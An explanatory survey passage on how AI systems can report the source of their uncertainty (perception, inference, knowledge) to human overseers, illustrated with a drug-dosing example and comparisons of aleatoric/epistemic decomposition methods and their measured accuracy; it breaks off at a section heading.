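# Separating perceptual, inferential and knowledge uncertainty in what AI systems report to overseers

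## Three sources of doubt and what an overseer could do about each

In uncertainty reporting, an AI system tells its overseers how far they can trust a given output. An overseer is a person who can accept, check, correct or stop what the system does. The report is usually a single confidence score for the whole answer. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed adding the reason for the doubt, because a system can go wrong at different stages. It may have misread the input (perceptual uncertainty). Its conclusion may not follow from what it read and knew (inferential uncertainty). Or it may lack a fact or skill that the task requires, or fail to recall it (knowledge uncertainty). Source attribution means assigning a doubt or a likely error to one of these three sources.

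### A drug chart and a score of 70%

Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses an AI assistant that reads photographed, handwritten drug charts and recommends doses. One chart orders 1.5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a patient who weighs 154 pounds. That is 70 kilograms, so the dose is 105 milligrams. The chart also lists a second drug that slows the body's clearance of the first, so a patient taking both should get a lower dose of the first.

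If the decimal point is faint and the assistant reads 15 instead of 1.5, it recommends 1,050 milligrams, a tenfold overdose. If it reads the chart correctly but doesn't convert the weight from pounds, it multiplies 1.5 by 154 and recommends 231 milligrams. If it reads and calculates correctly but has no knowledge of the interaction, it recommends 105 milligrams, and nothing in the photograph or the working looks wrong.

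Suppose the assistant attaches "70% sure" to its recommendation without saying what it is unsure about. If the pharmacist knew the doubt was about the handwriting, they would take a new photograph or check the paper chart. If it was about the calculation, they would check the working, and if it was about the drugs, they would look in a reference book. A sharper photograph would not fix a skipped conversion, and redoing the sum from the assistant's own transcription would only produce 1,050 milligrams again.

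That last case shows why inferential errors have to be defined conditionally. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, separate perceptual failures from reasoning errors "given correct perception". Fifteen times 70 is 1,050, so the reasoning in the misread case is sound and the only error is in the reading. They train a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to state one confidence for what it saw and another for how it reasoned. They then merge the two into a single score using the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. With 55% confidence in the reading and 95% in the reasoning, the merged score is about 70%. The score is the same if the two figures are swapped, although the pharmacist ought to do something different. Their scheme has no separate confidence for knowledge, so an unknown interaction could show up only as low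 confidence in the reasoning.

Other researchers match sources to remedies in much the same way. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, want a poor image to trigger image repair or a request for a clearer one, an ambiguous question to trigger a rewrite, and a missing fact to trigger a search for outside evidence. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) pairs ambiguous input with a clarifying question and a knowledge gap with retrieval from an external source. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), the source of uncertainty determines whether the system asks the user for clarification or calls a tool. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go furthest, in a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents. They want the system to state which answers are still possible, why it cannot choose between them, and what further information would help.

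Authors list different sources of doubt, and some doubts fit none of the three used here. For example, a legible chart may omit whether 105 milligrams is the dose for a day or for each administration. Only the prescriber can resolve this, because the assistant has read the chart correctly and no textbook has the answer. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, also count uncertainty about the person, such as whether the pharmacist relies too much on the assistant. They find that methods for measuring this are far less developed than methods for measuring the model's own uncertainty. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, object to expressing some doubts as numbers. They accept that a system can sensibly state a "70 percent likelihood" of bacterial infection. But a physician wondering whether to document possible domestic abuse faces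 a question of interpretation and values, which a percentage misdescribes whatever source of doubt the system names.

### What makes a single score good

A good confidence score has both calibration and discrimination, though a system can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right, so about 70% of answers marked 70% should be correct. Discrimination is how reliably the score gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

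Take ten dose recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and three assistants that give the same ten answers with different scores.

| Assistant | Confidence on the seven right answers | Confidence on the three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% on all | 90% on all | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| C | 80% on four, 60% on three | 80% on one, 60% on two | 0 | 0.62 |

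The calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence score. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, pairs every wrong answer with every right one, giving 21 pairs here, and is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means perfect ranking.

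Assistant A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which recommendations to check. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant score equal to the system's accuracy has no calibration error but cannot be used to rank answers. Assistant B ranks its answers well but is poorly calibrated. A pharmacist with time for three checks would catch every error by checking the lowest scores, but one who accepts anything above 85% would dispense all ten. Assistant C is calibrated and somewhat informative. Three checks among its 60% answers would find 1.2 errors on average, compared with 0.9 for three random checks.

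Ranking and calibration are easy to confuse in the research literature. Liang and colleagues surveyed 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. A high AUROC in one of those 81 papers is not evidence that answers given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time.

The same tests apply to scores for a single source, but they compare each score with the accuracy of that step rather than of the final answer. A perceptual confidence of 70% is calibrated if 70% of such readings are right, regardless of whether the final dose is right. This is harder to test because datasets usually record the right answer to a question but seldom record whether the model read the picture correctly. Xiao and colleagues had no such labels, so they used a substitute computed from the model's outputs.

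### The case for leaving the source out

If the pharmacist must dispense or refuse at once, the source of the uncertainty may not matter, because no investigation can follow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, but add that real decisions often allow refusal, delay or a step taken only to learn more. A pharmacist with a telephone and a drug reference usually has these options.

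Even for the forced choice, though, the 70% figure is not enough, because a 30% chance of giving 1,050 milligrams is far worse than a 30% chance of giving 231. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore define uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after choosing the best action available in the decision at hand. This definition favours a better number over a source label, because someone who had a probability for each possible dose and knew how much harm each mistake would do could decide without learning where the doubt arose.

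Kirchhof and colleagues also acknowledge that a calibrated number is simpler to use than a sentence of explanation when the recipient is another program that must abstain below some threshold. A hospital might also recheck the photograph, the sum and the interactions whenever confidence falls below 80%. Knowing the source of the doubt would then save only time, and how much would depend on how long each check takes.

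A deeper objection is that the sources may not be separable. Vo and colleagues warn against taking their own categories as evidence that every error has one identifiable source. In the drug chart example, an assistant that knew the drug's normal range would probably read the faint mark as 1.5, while one without that knowledge might read it as 15. Either a clearer photograph or a better grasp of pharmacology would have prevented the error, so it is unclear whether the assistant misread the chart or lacked a fact. A model's expectations about language can also cause errors by overriding the image, so that it reports the usual dose whatever the page shows.

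A wrong label might also do more harm than no label. If the assistant attributes its doubt to the handwriting when the real problem is the interaction, the pharmacist could take a second photograph, see a clear 1.5, and approve 105 milligrams with more confidence than before. A plain "70% sure" might have prompted the pharmacist to check more than the handwriting.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) raises a difficulty both for reports that give a probability of failure and for reports that name the source of doubt. Its key question about a system that acts in many steps is whether a wrong step now would change the outcome, and an overseer can't tell this from either kind of report. For example, a system may have a lot of perceptual doubt about a smudged ward number, but the dose is the same whichever ward it is.

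Given these objections, source reports are useful in fewer cases than their advocates sometimes suggest. They can help when an overseer has several possible checks and cannot run them all. Even then, the labels have to be right often enough to work better than a simple habit, such as always checking the handwriting first because it is the most common problem.

### Doubt that more information can remove

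An older division sorts uncertainty by whether anyone can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that more training data would not remove, given the available inputs. The standard example is a coin flip, for which even the best model can give only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who has no idea faces even odds, as with the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

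Perceptual, inferential and knowledge uncertainty can each be aleatoric or epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats reasoning uncertainty as aleatoric when the problem itself is ambiguous and epistemic when the model cannot reason robustly. In the drug chart example, both kinds can arise at every stage.

| Stage | More training data would not help, given these inputs | More training data could help |
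|---|---|---|
| Perception | The digit is smudged beyond reading in this photograph | The digit is clear, but the model has seen little handwriting of this style |
| Inference | The chart gives a weight without a unit, so two calculations are equally valid | The unit is there, but the model is unreliable at converting it |
| Knowledge | The interaction harms some patients, and nothing on the chart tells which | The interaction is well documented, but the model never learned it |

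The phrase "given these inputs" is an important qualification in the middle column. More training can't recover a digit that the camera did not capture, so the doubt is irreducible if this is the only photograph, but a second one in better light may resolve it in seconds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect in a classifier, where two categories that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when another is added. They conclude that the division between reducible and irreducible doubt depends on the setting. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the point to chatbots, which can make an apparently irreducible doubt reducible by asking a follow-up question.

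*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) calls doubt "effectively" aleatoric, relative to the available means of reducing it, if it remains after all of them have been used. The smudge is effectively irreducible for a pharmacist working from a scan of a chart that no longer exists, but a pharmacist at the bedside can easily resolve it. An overseer told only that the doubt is "irreducible" might give up when someone could resolve it by going to the bedside. The overseer therefore needs to know whether the doubt can be reduced, to decide whether to act, and at which stage it arose, to decide where to look. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the aleatoric-epistemic distinction too crude for language models and prefer to divide uncertainty by source. Other researchers dispute what the two terms mean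 and whether the usual entropy formula separates them at all.

### Measured doubt and reported doubt

The pharmacist's 70% figure could have come from engineers' measurements or from the assistant's own answer. Engineers could run the assistant on the same chart twenty times and count how many runs agree on 105 milligrams. They could also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each word or digit as it writes, or train a detector on its hidden states, the internal numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Alternatively, the assistant might have written "I am 70% sure" in its answer, which is called verbalized uncertainty. This method needs no repeated runs or access to the model's internals, and it can name the source of the doubt in plain language. But the statement is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it can misdescribe the model's uncertainty.

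The philosophy paper *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) distinguishes whether a system's information settles a question from whether the system treats the question as settled. A person with inconclusive evidence about alien life, for example, may feel certain that aliens exist. (Rosa calls the openness of the question in the evidence "epistemic uncertainty", which is not the machine-learning sense of the term.) On the drug chart, the ink may be equally consistent with 1.5 and 15 while every run of the assistant returns 15. Neither repeated runs nor an honest report would then show any doubt, even though the photograph gives good reason for it.

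Liang and colleagues use the word faithfulness for agreement between two uncertainty signals from the same model, such as its stated confidence and the consistency of its repeated answers. Kirchhof and colleagues worry that a model may fail at this by listing reasons for doubt because such lists were common in its training data, with no connection to its state on the case at hand. An assistant that adds "the handwriting may be unclear" to every chart would be failing in this way, even on charts where the warning happened to be correct.

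Faithfulness does not guarantee a correct attribution either. Suppose the assistant's readings of the digit vary from run to run, so its reported doubt about the handwriting matches the measurement. If the reading it settled on is correct and the dose is wrong because of the interaction, the pharmacist has a truthful report of the model's doubt but the wrong thing to check.

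## Splitting reducible from irreducible uncertainty

Researchers usually separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models that have learned the same task. If every model is unsure in the same way, that suggests aleatoric uncertainty, because the evidence probably leaves the question open. If each model is sure but their answers differ, that suggests epistemic uncertainty, because some of the models must lack knowledge that would settle the question. A formula from information theory uses this comparison to split the total uncertainty into two numbers, one for each kind.

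### The entropy formula

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes/no question, it ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has a probability of 100%, to 1 bit, when each has 50%. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed.

The formula needs several versions of a model that all fit the training data. Averaging their probabilities gives one combined prediction, and the entropy of that prediction is the total uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the standard way to divide it:

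H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y, Θ)

Y is the answer, and Θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. H(Y | Θ), the average entropy of the individual versions of the model, serves as the aleatoric part. I(Y, Θ), the mutual information between answer and parameters, serves as the epistemic part. It measures how much uncertainty about the answer would disappear, on average, if we learned the right parameters. In practice, engineers calculate it by subtracting the average entropy from the total.

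*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why the average entropy counts as aleatoric. If we assume one version of the model is right, the entropy left in its prediction can't come from doubt about which version is right. Since we don't know which one is, the formula averages this entropy over all of them.

Suppose two models estimate whether the patient in the drug chart example needs a lower dose.

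| Model 1 (yes/no) | Model 2 (yes/no) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

The combined prediction is 50/50 in the first three rows, so a single score would not distinguish them. In the third row, each model's own prediction has 0.47 bits of entropy, and disagreement between the models accounts for the other 0.53. Every score in the last row is zero, even if "yes" is wrong.

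Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether these terms are good measures and whether the total should be split into a sum at all. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, summarise their objections, two of which are easy to check by hand. First, complete ignorance does not get the highest epistemic score. If every probability of "yes" from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for two models that are certain of opposite answers. Second, the score depends on where the models' probabilities lie, not only on how far apart they are. The epistemic part is 0.03 bits for models at 40% and 60% but 0.06 bits for models at 75% and 95%, although both pairs are 20 points apart.

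An alternative formula uses variance. If *p* is one version's probability for an answer, the aleatoric part is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) and the epistemic part is the variance of *p* across versions. Both 20-point gaps then have an epistemic score of 0.01. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer this formula and write that it avoids the violations, but complete ignorance still scores only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the two versions with opposite certainties. The choice of formula can also change which part is larger. If two versions give an answer probabilities of 88% and 12%, the uncertainty is 53% aleatoric under the entropy formula but 58% epistemic under the variance formula.

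### Ensembles

The different versions usually come from an ensemble, which engineers build by training the same network several times from different random starting points. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* that training pushes every version towards the true probabilities, so if it succeeds, the versions agree and only the aleatoric part remains. If it fails, the versions tend to settle on different probabilities. This argument depends on the versions failing in different ways. If they all learn the same wrong fact from the same data, they agree, and the epistemic score is zero.

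In image recognition, where ensembles are practical to run, the aleatoric and epistemic scores tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty and tested them on two collections of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions to which the entropy formula applies. On ImageNet, the larger collection, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the photographs identically. An overseer can learn little from such similar scores about whether the uncertainty over a photograph is aleatoric or epistemic.

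Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rare in ImageNet, so the models have had less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the models' epistemic scores with disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the formulas.

They propose choosing a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph's internal representation lies from those of the training photographs, and used an ordinary network's uncertainty for the aleatoric part. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, so the high correlations are not inevitable. But the Mahalanobis method had an unusual advantage at detecting unfamiliar images, because its training included the same corruptions, at the same severity,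 as the test. The advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The aleatoric estimates were also weak, since almost every method's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement.

Training several full versions of a large language model usually costs too much, so Hou and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute with gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. They gave it five different sets of worked examples in separate prompts and treated each prompted version as a separate model. They tested this on AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people have marked as ambiguous or unambiguous. A working aleatoric score should be higher for the ambiguous questions, but the average was 0.13 for both groups.

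### Varying the question instead of the model

Hou and colleagues instead developed input-clarification ensembling, which keeps the model fixed and varies the question. For example, a drug chart might give the patient's weight as 154 with no unit. A language model first writes possible clarifications, here "the weight is in pounds" and "the weight is in kilograms". The assistant then answers each clarified version several times (ten in their experiments). Answers with the same meaning, such as "105 mg" and "105 milligrams", count as the same answer.

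If the assistant always recommends 105 milligrams for pounds and 231 for kilograms, the missing unit explains all the variation. The mutual information between the answer and the clarification is 1 bit, which the method counts as aleatoric. But if the assistant recommends each dose half the time, whichever unit it is given, clarifying the unit does not reduce the uncertainty. The mutual information is then zero, and the average entropy after clarification is 1 bit, which the method counts as epistemic.

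In an ensemble of models, average entropy isolates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and disagreement isolates the epistemic part. In an ensemble of clarifications, the roles are therefore reversed.

On 200 AmbigQA questions, the new aleatoric score detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the aleatoric score from the prompt-based ensemble. Replacing the generated clarifications with the dataset's own raised the AUROC to 0.90, so much of the remaining error came from failure to generate the right clarifications. Hou and colleagues note that some of these ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. On a second dataset, whose instructions they had made obviously ambiguous, the method reached 0.81 with generated clarifications.

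They also acknowledge that the epistemic label is strictly correct only if ambiguity in the input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) develops this into an objection. Suppose the drug interaction harms some patients and nobody can tell which. Even a perfectly informed model with a perfectly clear chart would be unsure whether a given patient will be harmed. The clarification method would classify that uncertainty as epistemic, which wrongly implies that improving the model would reduce it.

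Vashurin and colleagues argue that even if the leftover entropy is the only place where a single model's ignorance can appear, this shows only that a single model cannot express its epistemic uncertainty, and that calling something else "epistemic uncertainty" does not help.

They therefore use several models and several clarifications at once, which gives three terms:

- Specification uncertainty is how much the expected error would fall if the user said what they meant, and it calls for a question to the user.
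- Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between models, and it calls for a better model.
- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is whatever remains when the request is clear and the model is given. Neither remedy reduces it, so the only way to avoid the risk is to abstain.

Vashurin and colleagues tested these scores with three ensembles, two built from versions of a small Gemma model and one from four different models. The first task was to detect questions that lacked necessary information. In the CoQAR-U dataset, they had deleted the key words from a passage, and in AmbigQA the question itself was ambiguous. The second task was to detect wrong answers to clear questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three ensembles.

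| Score | Missing information, CoQAR-U | Ambiguous question, AmbigQA | Wrong answer to a clear question, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Total, without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.75–0.84 |

The ordinary total uncertainty score detected errors better than every component score in all six comparisons, so splitting uncertainty did not improve error detection. It did help in recognising when to ask the user a question, mostly on AmbigQA, where the total score did no better than chance. The epistemic score, which should reveal gaps in a model's knowledge, usually predicted errors less well than the residual aleatoric score.

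### A cheaper estimate from gradients

Grünefeld and colleagues start from how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the model's parameters, which avoids both ensembles and repeated answers. If a small change would move the probability a lot, other versions of the model that fit the training data equally well would probably disagree about the answer.

The gradient, *g*, lists these sensitivities, one for each parameter. For small changes, the variance of the probability across plausible versions is approximately *g*ᵀΣ*g*, where Σ describes how uncertain the parameters are and how their uncertainties are related. Estimating Σ requires the training data, which language model developers seldom release. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent of each other. The epistemic part then reduces to the squared length of the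 gradient, ‖*g*‖², and the aleatoric part is *p*(1 − *p*). Computing both takes a single forward and backward pass through the model and was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

The equal-uncertainty assumption is crude, but Grünefeld and colleagues argue that guessing Σ from other text is worse. In one test, they estimated Σ for a small classifier of newsgroup posts using posts on a single topic, such as science. Relative to scores based on all the topics, the resulting scores were lowest on the topic that supplied the posts. Assuming equal uncertainty distorted the scores less overall. On classification problems small enough for a slow reference method that samples many plausible parameter settings, the rank correlation between the shortcut and the reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

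They then tested four language models on TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The comparison method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct.

| Score | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric (gradient) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
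| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On factual recall, the epistemic score detected wrong answers barely better than chance. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and that factual errors can occur even when plausible parameter settings give similar predictions. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting fabricated facts than researchers had assumed.

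The method also cannot show whether epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is larger for a given answer, because the assumption about Σ leaves the overall scale of the epistemic score unknown. The score can rank one model's answers by epistemic uncertainty, but it cannot be compared with the aleatoric score. The scores also fail to transfer between models. A classifier trained on three models to predict errors from the two scores did no better than chance on the fourth.

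### Checking the aleatoric part against people

When competent people disagree about how to label an input, the input itself is probably ambiguous, so annotator disagreement offers an independent check on estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement both to train and to test a text classifier. The classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates attributes that people can understand and then derives the label from them. For a restaurant review, the attributes are the quality of the food and service, the ambiance and the noise level.

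Five small predictors estimate each attribute, and the variance between their estimates is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output that learns to predict how often annotators could not determine the attribute. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two cannot become a single score because different parameters produce them.

On a set of restaurant reviews in which annotators had marked 52% of the attribute labels "unknown", the aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the rate of "unknown" labels. The best comparison method reached 0.356, as did the new model without its separate output. The advantage therefore came from training on human disagreement, which the comparison methods had not used. Such disagreement is thus predictable from a review's text, but a developer needs several annotations per example to make use of it. On a dataset with 28 emotion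 categories, the correlation was only about 0.2.

The epistemic score was a weaker predictor of errors. Its rank correlation with errors on the reviews was about 0.3, compared with 0.19 for a similar ensemble without the new design.

Mukherjee and colleagues also divided the reviews into four groups, by whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were each high or low, and assigned an action to each group. Reviews with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty go to a person. Yet the model seems to have done best on this group, with 85.7% correct, against 78.8% for the group it may handle alone. (The paper labels these figures as gains in accuracy, but they appear to be plain accuracies.) A person checking for mistakes would therefore find them less often in the group marked for human review. The argument for reviewing that group is that reasonable people might disagree with the label,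 rather than that review would catch errors.

### Wording, knowledge and sampling

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* proposes three sources of uncertainty in place of the two-way division and scores each separately. Input ambiguity comes from the wording of the prompt, knowledge gaps from the model's parameters, and decoding randomness from the sampling step, in which software picks each next word partly by chance. In one of its examples, Gemma 3 27B correctly named the voice actor of a cartoon character when the software always picked the most likely next word, but sometimes named another actor when the software sampled at random. Changing the sampling method is enough to prevent this error, so a clearer question or a search would not be the obvious remedy.

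For each score, the procedure varies one source while holding the other two fixed, groups the resulting answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

- **Input ambiguity:** another language model rewrites the question in five ways that keep its meaning, and the model answers each rewrite once.
- **Knowledge gaps:** the researchers fine-tune five versions of the model on the dataset's training questions, with different random seeds. Each version answers the original question once. Fine-tuning changes only small add-on sets of parameters.
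- **Decoding randomness:** the original model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

The researchers tested how well each score detected wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Dataset and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
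| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score did no better than chance on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, probably because all five versions shared the same original parameters, which store most of the model's facts. Briefly fine-tuning small add-ons would not make the versions forget or learn different facts, so they would have the same gaps.

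The input score is also questionable. A rewrite that keeps the meaning of an ambiguous question also keeps its ambiguity, and a model may settle on the same interpretation each time. Hou and colleagues use clarifications that remove the ambiguity, which tests for it more directly. The rewrites measure how much the answer depends on wording. That dependence is a useful warning sign, but it can occur even when the question is clear, and then asking the user to clarify may not help.

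On the mathematics problems, Gemma's input and decoding scores were well below 0.5, so it tended to be more consistent when it was wrong. The paper interprets this as confident but mistaken reasoning. But on the same dataset, Hou and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo write out its reasoning before answering, and got an AUROC of 0.88 from the entropy of ten sampled answers. Differences in model, prompt and number of samples could explain the gap, so the low scores may not be typical of reasoning errors. The paper also describes two ways of marking answers as correct, word overlap in the main text and equivalent meaning in the appendix, which makes the exact values harder to interpret.

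The three scores do not add up to a total, and the researchers don't claim they do. An ambiguous prompt, for example, can spread probability over several readings, which makes sampled answers vary more. Ou and colleagues describe the same dependence in general terms, with uncertainty from the input and the parameters affecting the word probabilities and the sampling step. A high decoding score can therefore result from ambiguity, so the largest of the three scores does not necessarily identify the original cause.

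However, the scores helped to detect errors when used together. On TriviaQA, the failure rate was 17% when the input and decoding scores were both low and 83% when both were high. A single well-designed score could have done the same, so this result supports measuring uncertainty in several ways more than it supports identifying its source.

### A boundary that moves

All of these methods assume that uncertainty is either reducible or irreducible. But as Hüllermeier and Waegeman pointed out, the same uncertainty can be reducible in one setting and irreducible in another, and the second photograph in the drug chart example illustrated this. Liang and colleagues trace the distinction to risk analysis, citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), and define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that a given model cannot resolve.

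Changing the set of possible models can therefore move the boundary too. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random under a model that leaves out the details of the throw. A model that tracked the die's motion closely enough could predict the result, so the same uncertainty would become epistemic.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible by describing ignorance that more ordinary data would not remove. Suppose staff on one ward write a symbol on their charts that could mean either "per day" or "per dose". They always use it the same way, but the training data contains no charts from that ward. A million more charts from other wards would leave the model's uncertainty at 1 bit, while one page from this ward's handbook would remove it. The uncertainty is clearly epistemic,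 because anyone who knew the convention would have none, yet it is irreducible by the usual test of whether more of the same data would help.

The paper therefore proposes three classes. It leaves aleatoric uncertainty as it is and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the usual kind would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. This distinction matters to an overseer deciding whether to collect more examples or consult someone new.

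Researchers disagree about whether to keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two terms cannot cover all the quantities people use them for. According to the summary in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), these include uncertainty about a prediction, how much that uncertainty would shrink with more data, how well the model performs, and how spread out the data are. Sale and colleagues defended the distinction in 2026. They accept that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, but argue that the terms have a definite meaning once someone states what can change, such as the data, the inputs or the set of models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* similarly calls for stating which resource would reduce the uncertainty.

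This reply works, but an overseer who knows what would help, such as the missing weight unit, may no longer need the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are harder to separate in language-model agents, because the available information changes during the task. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that popular definitions of the two contradict each other and lose their meaning when a system can talk with its user. They want researchers to study, among other things, what users leave out of their requests.

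The three-way split of Vashurin and colleagues is a partial reply. They define aleatoric uncertainty for a fixed amount of information and separately measure how much a clarification would reduce it. If the pharmacist answers that the weight is in pounds, the system can recompute all three terms for the clarified chart, so the concepts still apply at each turn.

It is unclear whether this would work over a long task, because their experiments used single questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on uncertainty still uses single questions. It lists unsolved problems for agents, including combining uncertainty from different kinds of participants, modelling how uncertainty changes over an interaction, and building benchmarks detailed enough to test such estimates. An agent may also act on an early misreading, and a clarification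 may then come too late.

### Perception, inference and knowledge

The entropy formula takes only final answers as input, so it does not show where the uncertainty arose. Suppose two models recommend 105 and 1,050 milligrams, each with complete certainty. The formula gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty whether one model misread the decimal point, made an arithmetic error or was wrong about the drug's normal range. To find the cause of the disagreement, an engineer would have to compare the models' transcriptions and calculations, or give both models the same typed chart and see whether they still disagree.

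For perception, specification uncertainty comes closest to a useful signal, because it can measure how much missing visual information affects the answer. Vashurin and colleagues hid parts of photographs and asked questions about them. To estimate the score, they used an image generator to fill in each hidden area in five ways and measured how much the answers varied. The score distinguished photographs with large hidden areas from those with small ones with an AUROC of 0.66 on one dataset and 0.69 on another, while the epistemic score stayed at chance. But missing information is only one cause of perceptual error. If the decimal point is clearly visible and the assistant misreads it, filling in hidden areas would not reveal the error.

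Errors of inference do not correspond to either term. If a model makes a slip in only some runs, its sampled answers vary, and a single-model method may count that variation as aleatoric even though a more capable model would not make the slip. A mistake that the model repeats every time, such as never converting pounds to kilograms, produces no variation. An ensemble would detect it only if another version of the model handled the conversion differently.

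Epistemic scores have been weak at detecting missing knowledge, even though epistemic and knowledge uncertainty both concern what the model has not learned. On TriviaQA, where missing knowledge is the main cause of error, the epistemic scores from fine-tuned versions and from gradients were both at or near chance. Vashurin and colleagues did somewhat better on AmbigQA's clear questions, which also test recall, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.68. These methods detect disagreement between versions of a model, and versions with similar training often share the same gap. An assistant that never learned about the drug interaction could therefore recommend 105 milligrams with almost no epistemic uncertainty. For this reason, other researchers test directly whether a model knows a particular fact.

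## Measuring doubt about what the model perceived

Engineers can measure perceptual uncertainty directly by scoring a model's reading of its input before the model uses that reading. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots and self-driving vehicles. Its system gives one score to what a vision-language model sees in a camera image and another to the plan the model then writes. According to the paper, earlier methods gave such models a single score for both.

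### Conformal prediction

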